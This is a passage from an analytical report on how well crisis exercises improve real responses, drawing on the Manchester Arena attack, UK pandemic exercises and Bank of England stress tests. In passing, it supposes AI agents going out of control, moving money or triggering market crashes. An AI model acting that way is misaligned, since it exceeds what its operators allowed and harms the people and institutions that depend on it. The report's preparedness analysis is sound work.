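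The interviews provide better evidence, because people described particular decisions. After the exercises, staff in one emergency department began moving patients through in a single direction, and they did this on the night of the attack. They also treated parents and children together, which they said nobody had considered before. Another interviewee had learned to leave space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries, and was certain that this had changed which patients went to surgery. Blood supply staff had fixed some basic faults after an exercise, so they did not face them during the attack.

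The largest change was that the health service used the casualty plan. One interviewee said it would not have done so that night without the confidence it had gained from Socrates. Because the plan was in use, ambulance controllers did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, and hospitals knew roughly whom to expect. This counts as a result in Kirkpatrick's terms because the whole system worked differently. The evidence is also more persuasive than general praise, because the interviewee could name the decision and explain how the exercise had influenced it.

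There are still several reasons for caution:

- **Self-selection.** The two groups had similar jobs and experience, but keen staff may have been more likely to attend an exercise, respond to the attack and answer the survey. One interviewee said that some colleagues who responded on the night had actively wanted to take part in the exercises.
- **Self-report.** People described their own actions months later, when they knew the response had gone well. Some said that the changes had saved lives, but the researchers did not compare patients' outcomes with and without those changes.
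- **The researchers' position.** Three of the five worked in the emergency department of Public Health England, a government agency, when the exercises took place, though they did not help to deliver them.
- **The match between scenario and event.** Staff had practised for a suicide bombing in the same city, with the same plan, two months earlier. One interviewee panicked for a few minutes, found a card listing her tasks and then worked "like clockwork", but did not know whether she would have managed after six months.

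The exercises probably helped the health service respond, mainly because they gave it confidence in a new plan and exposed faults that staff could fix quickly. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings strong objective evidence that the exercises improved the response, but that goes too far for a study that relies on participants' own accounts. The evidence that the exercises made individual participants perform better than their colleagues is weak. The city's police and fire services struggled that night despite a joint exercise in 2016.

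### Tabletop exercises against live ones

The Manchester survey offers only weak evidence that live exercises help more than tabletops. Of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates, the live exercise, 24 (86%) said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who had attended Elsa, the tabletop. But only five people had attended the tabletop alone. Among the eight who had attended both, five credited the live exercise and three the tabletop, a difference too small to mean much. Elsa was also mainly for commanders, whereas most respondents had done hands-on jobs on the night, so a survey of commanders might have produced different results.

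Live exercises have a clearer advantage in finding problems. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* describes how a major trauma hospital used 103 actors made up to look injured, along with casualties represented on cards. The actors put staff under more stress, and the exercise revealed several problems that earlier tabletops had missed. Another tabletop might have revealed some of these, but a discussion is unlikely to show, for instance, that a ward has run out of working ventilators.

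*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring improvement. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each took part in two live exercises, four to 14 months apart. Staff had a few minutes' notice. The first scenario was a motorway crash involving chemicals, and the second was a terrorist attack with nerve gas, a shooting and a bomb, so staff could not just repeat their first response.

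The pharmacies carried out 69% of the actions the assessors expected in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The average time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. This drop understates the improvement, because the 23-minute average leaves out a pharmacy that never formed a team in the first exercise. That pharmacy formed one in four minutes in the second.

Three of the pharmacies had no disaster plan at first and wrote one between the exercises, so their improvement could have come from the plan. The fourth had a plan from the start. It gathered its team in five minutes both times, but at first carried out only 71% of the expected actions, little better than the others. After practising and revising its plan, it carried out 85%. This suggests that a plan helps people start quickly, and that they need practice to do the rest well. But this is only one pharmacy, and the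 study had no comparison group. The assessors included the pharmacies' own chiefs, who knew which exercise was the second, and every pharmacy faced the scenarios in the same order.

Trials that compare teaching methods have conflicting results. Mahdi and colleagues include a randomised trial of 60 nurses in India in which discussing cases worked better than simulation exercises. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, a review, describes a comparison of 40 nursing students learning to respond to bioterrorism, in which those who used simulation retained more knowledge and had better practical skills than those who attended a workshop. According to another review, *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, lectures improved preparedness more when teachers combined them with tabletop exercises.

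How researchers measured success may explain part of the conflict. The Indian trial used multiple-choice questions, which suit people who have been discussing cases. A test of whether nurses can put on protective suits would probably favour those who had practised. Prashanth and colleagues' review also includes a study of full-scale and tabletop exercises among 45 paramedic students in Saudi Arabia, but that study measured the students' competence, not how they behaved in an emergency. None of these studies shows that either format leads to a better response to a real event.

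### How quickly people forget

Even people who learn a great deal from an exercise may forget it before they need it. In *Primary mass casualty incident triage* (2018), Dittmar, Wolf and colleagues describe a four-hour course they gave to teach ambulance staff and disaster volunteers in Bavaria to triage casualties. Afterwards each person triaged 20 dummies, with the rules written out in front of them, and needed 90 points out of 100 to pass.

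At first 91% passed. About 15 months later, 50% did, and among professional paramedics the pass rate fell from 89% to 33%. The researchers had planned to follow the group for up to three years without more training, but stopped because performance had fallen too far. After a 45-minute refresher lecture, 89% passed.

The pass rates make the decline look steeper than it was. The average score fell only from 95 to 91, but that pushed many people below the pass mark. The paramedic figures are also unreliable, since only nine paramedics took the second test. Still, some mistakes were serious. Across the whole group, the share of patients whose urgency staff underestimated rose from 10% to 19%. It is encouraging that a modest refresher reversed the decline, though nobody tested how long the effect lasted.

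Other studies disagree about how quickly people forget. Dittmar and colleagues cite earlier work in which triage skills had declined after six months in one case and three in another. *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* reports that some skills fell to what may be unacceptable levels as early as 30 days after training. In contrast, *Improved and sustained triage skills in firemen after a short training intervention* found no significant loss six months after a one-hour lesson. However, 41% of the firefighters did not return for that test, and they may have been the ones who had forgotten most.

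Skills and knowledge seem to fade at different rates, but the evidence is mixed on which fades faster. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care*, a review of training for emergencies in childbirth, cites evidence that resuscitation skills fade faster than knowledge. It also describes a hospital where staff kept their skills for six months but lost some of their knowledge, and a British trial in which knowledge lasted a year.

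These studies mostly tested people on specific medical tasks after a course, so they are only a rough guide to what the duty director would remember from a tabletop exercise. She might remember how slowly the records company reconnects hospitals, because it surprised her, but forget the order in which she must notify people. It is safest to assume that a yearly exercise leaves some participants out of practice for part of the year.

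### What would have to be true of an AI-related shock

Most of this evidence comes from medicine. One study looks at cyberattack exercises, which are closer to the shocks that AI could cause, but it measures success in the exercise rather than in a real event. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) followed 76 learners in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the teams investigated suspicious connections, advised users and answered emails from simulated colleagues. Each team had up to 18 tasks.

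The researchers compared the kind of thinking each task required with the kind the team's emails showed. A task might call for a judgement, such as whether to inform the national cybersecurity agency, while the team only asked for more data. On a scale from zero to two, a team's odds of completing the task were about a third lower for each extra point of mismatch. But the mismatch explained only about 4% of the variation in success. A computer model that used the emails' text and records of the team's actions predicted success much better. Given one completed task and one missed task, it would give the completed one a higher chance of success about 80% of the time.

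These results could help a facilitator notice when a team is in trouble, but they do not show that the exercise made anyone better at handling an attack. Strong teams may have been strong before they started, and the researchers did not follow any team into a real incident. Even in the field closest to AI-related shocks, the best recent evidence does not show whether exercises change what people do in a real event.

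The case for exercises about AI therefore depends on how far the medical findings apply to AI-related shocks. At least four conditions would have to hold, and some shocks meet them better than others.

**People must recognise the event.** It was obvious in Manchester that a bomb had gone off, and a ransomware attack is almost as obvious. But if a shared AI model began to give slightly wrong advice, the duty director might not realise that she was in the situation she had rehearsed. An exercise that opens by announcing the problem gives no practice in noticing it.

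**For an exercise to help, the event must come before people forget what they learned, or they must refresh it.** Prashanth and colleagues suggest holding exercises shortly before predictable hazards such as storms and floods, but AI-related shocks have no season to plan around. It might make sense to hold a refresher when a much more capable model is released, but criminals could take months to exploit the model, and a fault at a shared provider could happen at any time.

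**The rehearsed response must still fit the real event.** Neither the city's hospitals nor the injuries that a bomb causes changed much between March and May 2017, but attackers' tools can change considerably in that time. If the ministry practises making a decision within an hour and a later attack spreads in ten minutes, its staff will have learned to decide too slowly. Skills such as running a ward on paper should last longer than instructions for blocking a particular kind of attack. The Swiss pharmacies offer some hope, because their staff improved even though the second disaster differed from the first.

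**Someone who has practised must be able to act in time.** In Manchester, experienced staff could guide their colleagues over a night's work, and the same could happen in a hospital cyberattack that lasts for days. But if AI trading agents start a crash that unfolds in minutes, or an agent that can move money goes out of control, the person on duty may have to act alone. The Bavarian results are therefore worrying, because many staff fell below the pass mark even with written rules in front of them.

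An attack that shuts down hospital computers comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and loss of control over AI agents is probably furthest from meeting them. But the Manchester exercises also had benefits that did not depend on anyone's memory. Once staff had fixed the faults in the blood supply, colleagues who had never attended an exercise benefited too. The ministry could benefit in the same way from a protocol that lets any duty director disconnect a hospital, if somebody issues it.

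## Do institutions fix what exercises find?

Until somebody writes the protocol for disconnecting hospitals, the ministry's exercise leaves them as exposed as before.

### From a finding to a change

The protocol is an easy case, because the ministry's own lawyers can draft it. The records company's slow reconnection is harder, and fixing it would take six steps:

1. Somebody notices the problem during the exercise and raises it in the debrief.
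2. The after-action report describes the problem plainly enough for a reader who was not in the room.
3. One person or organisation takes responsibility for solving it. This is awkward here, since the ministry needs the faster service but the company employs the engineers.
4. That owner gets a budget, in this case to train and pay more engineers.
5. The owner accepts a deadline, and somebody with authority asks what happened when it passes.
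6. The ministry retests, for instance by having the company reconnect ten hospitals in a day.

A finding can get lost at any of these steps. British public inquiries have traced several lost findings because they could demand the documents and question the people involved.

### Winchester Accord and the Manchester Arena attack

In May 2016, a year before the Manchester Arena bombing, the city's emergency services held a live exercise called Winchester Accord. It simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen on the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. Michael Lawlor, a fire station manager, later told the public inquiry that the fire and ambulance services both expected the police to call them to an agreed point, where commanders would discuss the risks of sending crews in. The services communicated badly, Counter Terror Business reports. Firefighters reached the simulated bombing 90 minutes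 late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*.

Much of the early response depended on one police inspector, the force duty officer, who has broad command responsibilities in the first stage of an emergency. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, found that the officer playing this role in the exercise was overwhelmed. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a robust response, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*.

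The services had other warnings that year. The Independent reports that in July, Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room, the foyer where the bomber struck ten months later. In November, police inspectors told an assistant chief constable that a force duty officer might be unable to cope with an attack by roaming gunmen, according to Ng's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (2021).

The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that on 22 May 2017 the force duty officer declared a terrorist attack of the kind the services had rehearsed, but did not tell the other services. The services' commanders did not meet in one place and had no effective way to communicate. Only one paramedic was in the City Room during the first 44 minutes, and only three went in at all. Firefighters had suitable stretchers but stayed away for more than two hours. Police officers, Arena staff and members of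 the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables.

Saunders concluded that one of the 22 people who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better. That judgement covers the whole response, and nobody can know whether acting on the lessons of Winchester Accord would have saved him. But two of the problems in the response, an overloaded police officer and fire crews waiting for word, had also occurred in the exercise.

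Saunders found that debriefs had been less effective than they might have been, so some problems never became clear findings. He also found that the services did not always fix the shortcomings they had identified. Greater Manchester Police conceded in their *Statement in response to Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume Two Report* (2022) that they had not acted on what they learned from earlier exercises.

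The three emergency services made changes quickly after the attack. According to a list of improvements by Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, they introduced a shared radio channel that same month, and their control rooms tested it three times a day. In June they gained a dedicated line to the force duty officer, and in November they held an exercise without notice to test their initial response to a major attack. They had gone from identifying problems to retesting their response in about six months. The list is the fire service's own account and doesn't show how well the changes worked, but the services probably had the means to set up a radio channel and a telephone line in 2016.

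The hospitals made better use of what they had learned from their own exercises that spring. Saunders accepted that the draft plan for distributing casualties had worked well, though he was concerned about how long it took to get patients to hospital. His finding supports what hospital staff told Skryabina and colleagues, and he had no stake in the exercises. The hospitals could make many of their changes on their own, whereas no single service in Manchester could fix the link between the police and the fire crews.

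### Fifteen years of pandemic exercises

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, is the most detailed record of what a government did with its exercises. It covers thirteen main UK exercises between 2003 and 2018, on influenza, Ebola and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS.

The first, Exercise Shipshape, took place in June 2003 after the UK confirmed a case of SARS. Its lessons concerned contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at the border, protective equipment, spare capacity in the health service and a strategy for care homes. Most of these issues came up again in later exercises, and most were still problems in 2020. Hallett concludes that officials had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, which became "an end in themselves".

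One exercise did come shortly before a real improvement. In March 2015, hospitals in England tested whether they could treat several Ebola patients at once. They were confident they could cope with one, but raised serious concerns about more. Soon afterwards the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which included four new treatment centres for airborne infections. Hallett counts the programme among the UK's successes, but the exercise deserves only part of the credit, because the main reason for the programme was the threat from diseases such as MERS. Each centre had two beds, so the programme suited an outbreak of a few patients and gave little protection against an epidemic.

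#### Exercise Alice

In February 2016, health officials in London discussed an imagined outbreak of MERS that grew from three patients to 50, with 650 possible contacts. They asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real outbreak the year before. The exercise led to 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the South Korean response and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

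The Department of Health was supposed to assign these actions to people, but never did. The department's most senior official told the inquiry that it had partly carried out some of them. It did not produce the South Korean paper or plan for quarantine. It had a separate project on how East Asian countries used quarantine, but put it on hold while deciding which work to prioritise, and had not resumed it by 2020.

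The failure to produce the briefing paper is telling because a few officials could presumably have written it in weeks. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of how Asian countries responded might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. Alice's findings completed the second step on the path but not the third, which required someone to take responsibility for them.

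#### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus, held in October 2016, was far larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, including officials from 13 government departments, the health service and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis centre.

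The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Players had relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which lacked the capacity to take them.

Unlike Alice, Cygnus led to follow-up work that had owners and a deadline. Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed pandemic flu with a ministerial sub-committee in February 2017. The following month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board under the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. The board was to finish its work by early 2018.

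Some findings had already been omitted at earlier stages. At their meeting, ministers did not refer to the conclusion that the country was unready. They did agree to consider three useful ideas: encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and looking at more radical ways to slow transmission. The board's April 2017 work plan left out all three.

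In August 2017 a senior official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. By April 2018 the board had missed its deadline, and ministers promised an update in early 2019. The sub-committee meant to oversee the board last met in February 2017, and the board itself did not meet for a year from November 2018.

Officials had turned to Operation Yellowhammer, the UK government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. It also interrupted pandemic work in Scotland and Northern Ireland. London's delay in updating the UK's 2011 pandemic strategy held up work in Wales, where officials seem to have thought they should wait for the update.

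Official figures on how many corrective actions institutions complete seem to be rare, but Hallett gives two for Cygnus. Across the UK, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise. In Scotland, eight of 22 recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic began.

The two figures don't allow a fair comparison between governments, because the dates and responsibilities differ. They also give every lesson equal weight. The UK board had completed a draft emergency law and some work on managing deaths, but had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care. An institution could raise its completion rate by drafting documents first and leaving the expensive work until last.

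The follow-up to Cygnus also provides the clearest support so far for the substitution view. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that officials had informed him of the exercise and the board. Although the exercise had given an alarming result, he was reassured that there was a structure, with resources, to deal with the problems. Four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year. Hancock had an interest in explaining why he had not intervened, so his account needs some caution. But it shows how a minister could take the existence of a committee as evidence that its work was being done.

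### Why the work stopped

Officials and ministers mostly blamed a lack of people and money. Yellowhammer was an extreme case, but at least 32 emergencies involving the Cabinet Office had forced officials to change their priorities since 2009. A plan for fixing problems is therefore unlikely to work if it depends on quiet years.

Some ministers argued that Yellowhammer also helped. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could later move to pandemic work, built up stocks of medicines and learned more about supply chains. Hallett accepts that there were benefits, but thinks the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer because it was already behind when those preparations took over.

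She also blames bureaucracy, secrecy, and the loss of knowledge as ministers and officials changed jobs. Euphemisms in reports made it hard to tell whether officials had completed a task. Officials wrote long plans and guidance when they needed laboratories, staff and equipment. In many fields, responsibility lay with so many bodies that it was hard to hold anyone to account. For example, public health officials who reviewed arrangements at ports in 2017 found no document describing how the many agencies there should work together. The Department of Health agreed to a programme of improvements in November 2019, too late to complete it before Covid-19 arrived.

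Secrecy kept the findings from people who might have pressed for action or made changes themselves. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022, through the inquiry's work. Its chief executive said that knowing how important quarantine might be would have changed local planning. The association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The Royal College of Nursing and private care homes could not learn from Cygnus either, although the exercise had found a serious weakness in social care.

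### What the scenarios left out

Fixing every problem the exercises found would still have left a large gap, because no exercise in any of the four nations had simulated a pandemic of a new infectious disease. Officials had therefore never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

Part of the cause was how officials divided up the risks. They expected a pandemic to be influenza and planned mainly to deal with its consequences, while they expected diseases such as MERS and Ebola to be dangerous but rare. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. Alice therefore covered containing an outbreak of 50 patients. Cygnus covered a pandemic affecting half the population, but it began in week seven, too late for players to stop the virus early on. Nobody in the health department or Public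 Health England asked how the country might contain a new disease that spread like influenza.

Cygnus also involved only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate emergency services, councils and other local bodies. For the inquiry, two experts on health inequality examined material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

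Hallett argues that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had held better exercises and acted on them. This is plausible for social care, protective equipment and quarantine, which had come up repeatedly in exercises. It is less certain for the rest, because officials in 2017 had to choose among many warnings without the inquiry's hindsight about which ones mattered. Even if they had implemented all 22 lessons from Cygnus, they would probably not have built a system of mass testing, because the scenario gave them no reason to.

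The same could happen with AI. A ministry might hold one exercise about a sophisticated attack on a single hospital and another about a long failure at a shared supplier. It could fix every problem it found and still have no plan for an attack that spreads through the supplier to every hospital at once.

### What the government has changed

Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through to repeated waves over several years. She wants governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should name the steps and the organisation responsible for each. A single archive should hold the reports and plans so that new officials can find them. She also wants governments to report to their parliaments at least every three years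 on the recommendations they have accepted, the timetable and their progress.

These proposals deal mainly with the later steps on the path. Publishing an action plan would have shown within months that actions from Exercise Alice had no owners. Progress reports might have revealed that the flu board went a year without meeting. Neither would have funded extra capacity in social care, but ministers would have had to say openly that they had rejected or postponed it.

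The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with the inquiry's recommendations. It set up a single cabinet committee on resilience, supported by a board of senior officials that meets monthly, and promised to record and track progress. It also planned a large national exercise every year for four years, each ending in a report with recommendations. Officials have published five editions of a digest of lessons and guidance on managing such lessons.

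Annual exercises will help only if departments can keep up with the findings. If each exercise produced 22 lessons and departments completed them at the same rate as after Cygnus, the list of unfinished work would grow every year. The new committee is better placed than the flu board to prevent this, because it has a wider remit and a standing group of officials. But the flu board also began with ministers' support, two departments in charge and a work plan.

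The first pandemic exercise under the new arrangements was Pegasus, planned for 2025. If it ended by December 2025, then under Hallett's timetable the government should have published a report by the end of March 2026 and an action plan by the end of June. The number of actions it has completed and retested a year or two later will matter more than meeting these deadlines, since Cygnus also produced a frank report.

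### Cases in which the fixes held

Finance offers a more encouraging example than Cygnus. The Bank of England found that the British financial sector had implemented the recommendations from its previous exercise by the time it held the next one in 2018. That same year, officials were struggling to finish their pandemic work.

In May 2026 the G7 group of large economies held a cross-border exercise that tested improvements drawn from earlier exercises. Retesting matters because an institution can adopt a change that doesn't work in practice. The ministry could issue its protocol on time and then discover, in a second exercise, that the duty director cannot find the number for the records network at night.

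Neither example is as well documented as the failures. The Bank of England helps to run the exercises whose follow-up it was judging. Implementing or testing a change does not prove that it solved the problem, and neither example includes a real crisis on the scale of Covid-19. Failures usually lead to an inquiry after people have died, while the evidence for successes tends to come from the organisers' own reports. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore reflect who examined them and how thoroughly.

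### What separates the two groups

Cost explains part of the difference. Officials finished a draft law and reorganised some procedures, but did not create spare capacity in a social care system that was already short of staff. But cost cannot explain why nobody wrote the paper on South Korea, or why Manchester's control rooms did not share a radio channel until after a bombing.

Ownership seems to matter more. Hospital managers in Manchester had the authority to change their own departments, whereas nobody in particular was responsible for the actions from Alice, and several services shared the problem that Winchester Accord exposed. But a named owner is not enough. Cygnus had a board with two chairs and still missed its deadline, and the ministers who should have asked about the delay had stopped meeting.

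Finance's greatest advantage may be outside supervision. The Bank of England supervises many of the firms that take part in its exercises, so it can ask what they have done and put pressure on those that have done nothing. The firms also lose money when their systems fail. No comparable supervisor checks on a health department, unless parliament or an auditor takes an interest. This explanation fits the cases but remains an inference, because nobody has compared similar institutions with and without such a supervisor.

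A planned retest gives officials another reason to finish the actions from an exercise. They know the next exercise will start from the last one's findings, so an unfinished action will embarrass them in front of their colleagues. British pandemic exercises did not build on earlier findings in this way, and players kept discovering the same weaknesses as though they were new.

Real disasters put the most pressure on institutions to change. Manchester's services made changes within weeks of the bombing. South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation wards after MERS, and Taiwan, which had experienced SARS, could also increase testing quickly when Covid-19 appeared. The UK had only one confirmed case of SARS and learned about both diseases largely from exercises and other countries' reports. Exercises are meant to teach the same lessons without the deaths, but they don't create the public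 anger that pushes ministers to fund changes.

Institutions preparing for AI-related shocks share some of the advantages seen in finance and some of the problems seen in Manchester. A bank that finds a weakness in its own systems can repair it, and its supervisor can check the repair. But if a hospital depends on an AI model from a foreign company, the hospital and its ministry may have no power over that company. Fixing a weakness would then require a contract, a new law or a second supplier, all of which take time and money.

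Delay will probably be the bigger problem. The flu board gave itself about a year, but most of its work was still unfinished more than two years after that deadline. Influenza changed little in the meantime. If the ministry took as long to act on an exercise about AI-enabled attacks, criminals would have several new generations of models before the ministry finished.

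## Can joint exercises expose failures that no single institution would see?

Institutions leave some weaknesses unfixed because they cannot find them alone. In the health ministry's exercise, ordering every hospital off the network was a defensible plan, and reconnecting three a day may have been fast enough for the records company's usual repairs. Together they were dangerous, because hospitals would all be disconnected and then have to wait their turn to reconnect.

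### How sound plans fail together

Suppose ten banks process their payments through the same cloud provider, and each has a contract with the same back-up supplier in case the provider fails. The supplier has room for only three banks. Each bank tests its plan separately by switching to the back-up on a quiet Sunday, and all ten pass. When a supervisor then tells all ten to switch on the same morning, three get in and the other seven cannot process payments.

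The banks ran their separate tests honestly, and each correctly found that the supplier could support it, but nobody asked whether the supplier could support all of them at once.

The banks could not have spotted the problem in their own records either, because each bank's outage history would look the same whether or not it shared a cloud provider with the others. Suppose a provider fails on one day in 100. If the ten banks used ten separate providers that failed independently, four or more banks would need the back-up on the same day, enough to overload it, about once in 1,400 years. Because they share a provider, all ten need it on one day in 100, so an overload is about 5,000 times more likely.

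The back-up supplier could have exposed the problem, since it knows that it has sold the same space several times. But it earns more by keeping quiet, as long as its customers rarely need the space at the same time. A supervisor could have found out by asking every bank to name its back-up, but that list would not show how the seven stranded banks and their customers would react. The banks might hold on to cash that others were expecting, or customers might empty the cash machines of the three banks that still worked. Organisers need a joint exercise to observe reactions like these.

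### Fifty firms and a two-week shock

The ten banks are invented, but the Bank of England (2024) found comparable problems in real firms' plans. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, a joint stress test in which no money moved, it asked around 50 firms how they would respond to the same shock in financial markets. The Bank launched the exercise, which it calls the first of its kind in the world, in June 2023 and published the final report in November 2024.

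An ordinary stress test covers one type of firm, usually banks. The Bank of England wanted to include the firms that banks deal with, because recent trouble had spread through them. In 2022, for instance, pension schemes and the funds that help them hedge their future payments sold about £38 billion of gilts (British government bonds) in three weeks.

The participants were large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses (which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it). Together they accounted for more than 60% of trading in gilts in 2023. The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and pension consultants.

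The scenario started with a sudden rise in geopolitical tension and lasted ten working days. The Bank gave participants a story for each day and figures for about 40 market variables. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, which means gilt prices fell. The extra interest investors demand to hold corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points. A medium-sized hedge fund also collapsed, which gave every lender reason to worry about further failures.

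In the first round, the non-bank firms modelled how each day would affect them, then explained what they would do and why. Banks described how they would treat these clients. All participants estimated how much margin they would pay to or receive from one another. Margin is the cash or securities a firm hands over to cover actual or possible losses on its trades, and a firm can owe a great deal of it within a day when markets move fast.

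The Bank could then compare the funds' plans with what their banks said they would do. Many funds planned to raise cash through repo, in effect a short-term loan secured on bonds. The Bank had asked the banks, client by client, whether they would renew existing repo and lend more. The banks said they would renew almost all of it, but would lend more to fewer than 20% of the participating clients. More than half of the fund managers had counted on extra repo for at least some urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have turned down.

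Each bank's refusal to lend was prudent. The banks had enough money, and many were willing to borrow from the Bank of England, but they did not want to lend more to clients that might fail in the middle of a crisis. The funds' plans would also have been sensible if the loans had been available.

The estimates of initial margin, a deposit against possible future losses, were even further apart. The median estimate by firms that deal directly with clearing houses was about nine times the clearing houses' own figure. The firms had assumed that margin would jump as it had in earlier crises, such as early 2020, when the total held by clearing houses worldwide rose by 40%. But clearing houses calculate margin partly from recent data, which already included those crises, so they would have raised it by less than 5%. This mistake was fairly harmless because the firms had prepared to post more margin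 than they would have needed, but the Bank warns that the same method could lead them to underestimate margin in a different crisis.

In the second round, the Bank told participants about such mismatches and worsened the scenario to reflect their combined responses. For example, firms had planned to sell so many company bonds that the Bank lowered the price further and asked whether they would change their plans. Almost all still wanted to sell. Many pension schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell first, and their fund managers had little freedom to change the order. Some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds at the lower price, but many other possible buyers would have needed weeks or months to act.

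The figures for sterling company bonds resemble the ten banks and their back-up. Pension schemes and their hedging funds wanted to sell about £4 billion of the safer bonds. Banks were willing to take about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. If the exercise had included only the pension schemes, the market might have seemed able to cope. But insurers, investment funds and some banks were selling too, and about £3 billion of sell orders found no buyer. Even at the lower prices in the second round, about £2 billion remained unsold.

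The gilt market held up better. Non-bank firms met most of their margin calls, which totalled about £94 billion, by pledging securities they already owned. They sold only about £4.7 billion of gilts, which banks and hedge funds bought. Those sales used up 70% of what the banks were willing to hold without charging more for the risk. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

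This reassuring result soon became outdated because hedge funds' borrowing changed. The exercise started from firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market. By late 2024 they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank calculated that if banks cut this lending by 10% during a similar shock, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, more than doubling the sales in the exercise. The Bank therefore puts more weight on how firms behaved than on the amounts, and says the exercise was not a forecast.

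The exercise strongly supports the discovery view. Large, sophisticated funds learned that they were counting on loans they would probably not get, which their own stress tests could hardly have shown them. But much of this came from comparing written answers, as an official would do with the filings in Mengesha's proposed registry. The second round went further, because firms had to respond to the combined damage their plans would do. The Bank learned only in this round that lower prices would not stop the selling.

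### What the report to the G7 adds

*System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by staff of the Banque de France and the Bank of England, warns that non-bank firms may overestimate how much repo they could obtain in a crisis. This warning rests largely on the exercise that produced the British finding, so it does not independently confirm that finding. However, a similar exercise that French authorities began in October 2025 has also drawn attention to repo and to how firms handle margin calls. In both countries, firms' expectations varied widely, and some were far from what happened in the exercise.

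The report also describes how British firms later reconsidered their assumptions about other firms and changed their own stress tests, for instance to estimate their cash and collateral needs at the same time. The Bank of England used the results to support a discussion paper on sending more gilt repo through clearing houses. These steps are useful, but the organisers are reporting on their own exercise, and no comparable crisis has shown whether the firms' new assumptions are better.

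Central banks can also test the whole system with a computer model, without involving firms. They can run a model quickly and often, which would help with a problem like the hedge funds' change of position. But models tend to give similar firms the same average behaviour, which hides differences that can cause trouble. If the ten banks were all modelled as an average bank with a working back-up, the results would show no problem. Asking the firms takes longer and costs them more, but they can give reasons as well as numbers. The French authorities combined the two methods. They used a model to help set the size of the shock, and can use it again to estimate how the sales firms reported would affect prices.

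### When the systems stop

The British exercise simulated a market shock without a payment system failure, but a real crisis could combine the two. Liz Oakes explained in a Bank of England speech that an outage could stop firms from handing over collateral or meeting margin calls. It could also frighten customers into withdrawing their money.

British authorities rehearse such outages in two main ways. Firms and authorities hold SIMEX, a simulation for the whole financial sector, every two years, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. The Bank also runs a cyber and operational stress test.

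In the 2018 SIMEX exercise, the Treasury, the regulators and 29 important firms responded in real time to a broad and prolonged cyberattack. Afterwards, the firms assessed what would happen if a major international bank stayed offline for a long time, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*. Financial Institutions News' *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise* (2019) explains that firms differed widely in how much risk they would accept before suspending services, which could have affected the rest of the market. A cautious bank might stop making payments that a less cautious one was waiting for. Both policies could be reasonable, but the banks would not discover the conflict by rehearsing separately.

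The 2024 cyber stress test examined the same kind of decision in more detail. Participants modelled a suspected attack on the systems that settle transactions between financial firms, then a confirmed attack and a longer one. They modelled and responded to the scenario well but did not fully understand how their decisions could endanger the financial system, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. The Bank of England expects the system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even after a severe disruption. A bank that disconnects to protect itself can make meeting that deadline harder for everyone else.

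Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that payments between large institutions can be too complex and specialised for another service to take over, so switching services may not solve the problem. Firms would then have to decide which payments to make first. Prioritising the payments most important to the financial system might seem unfair to some customers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, clarified how its fairness principle applied, a question no firm could have settled by testing its own computers.

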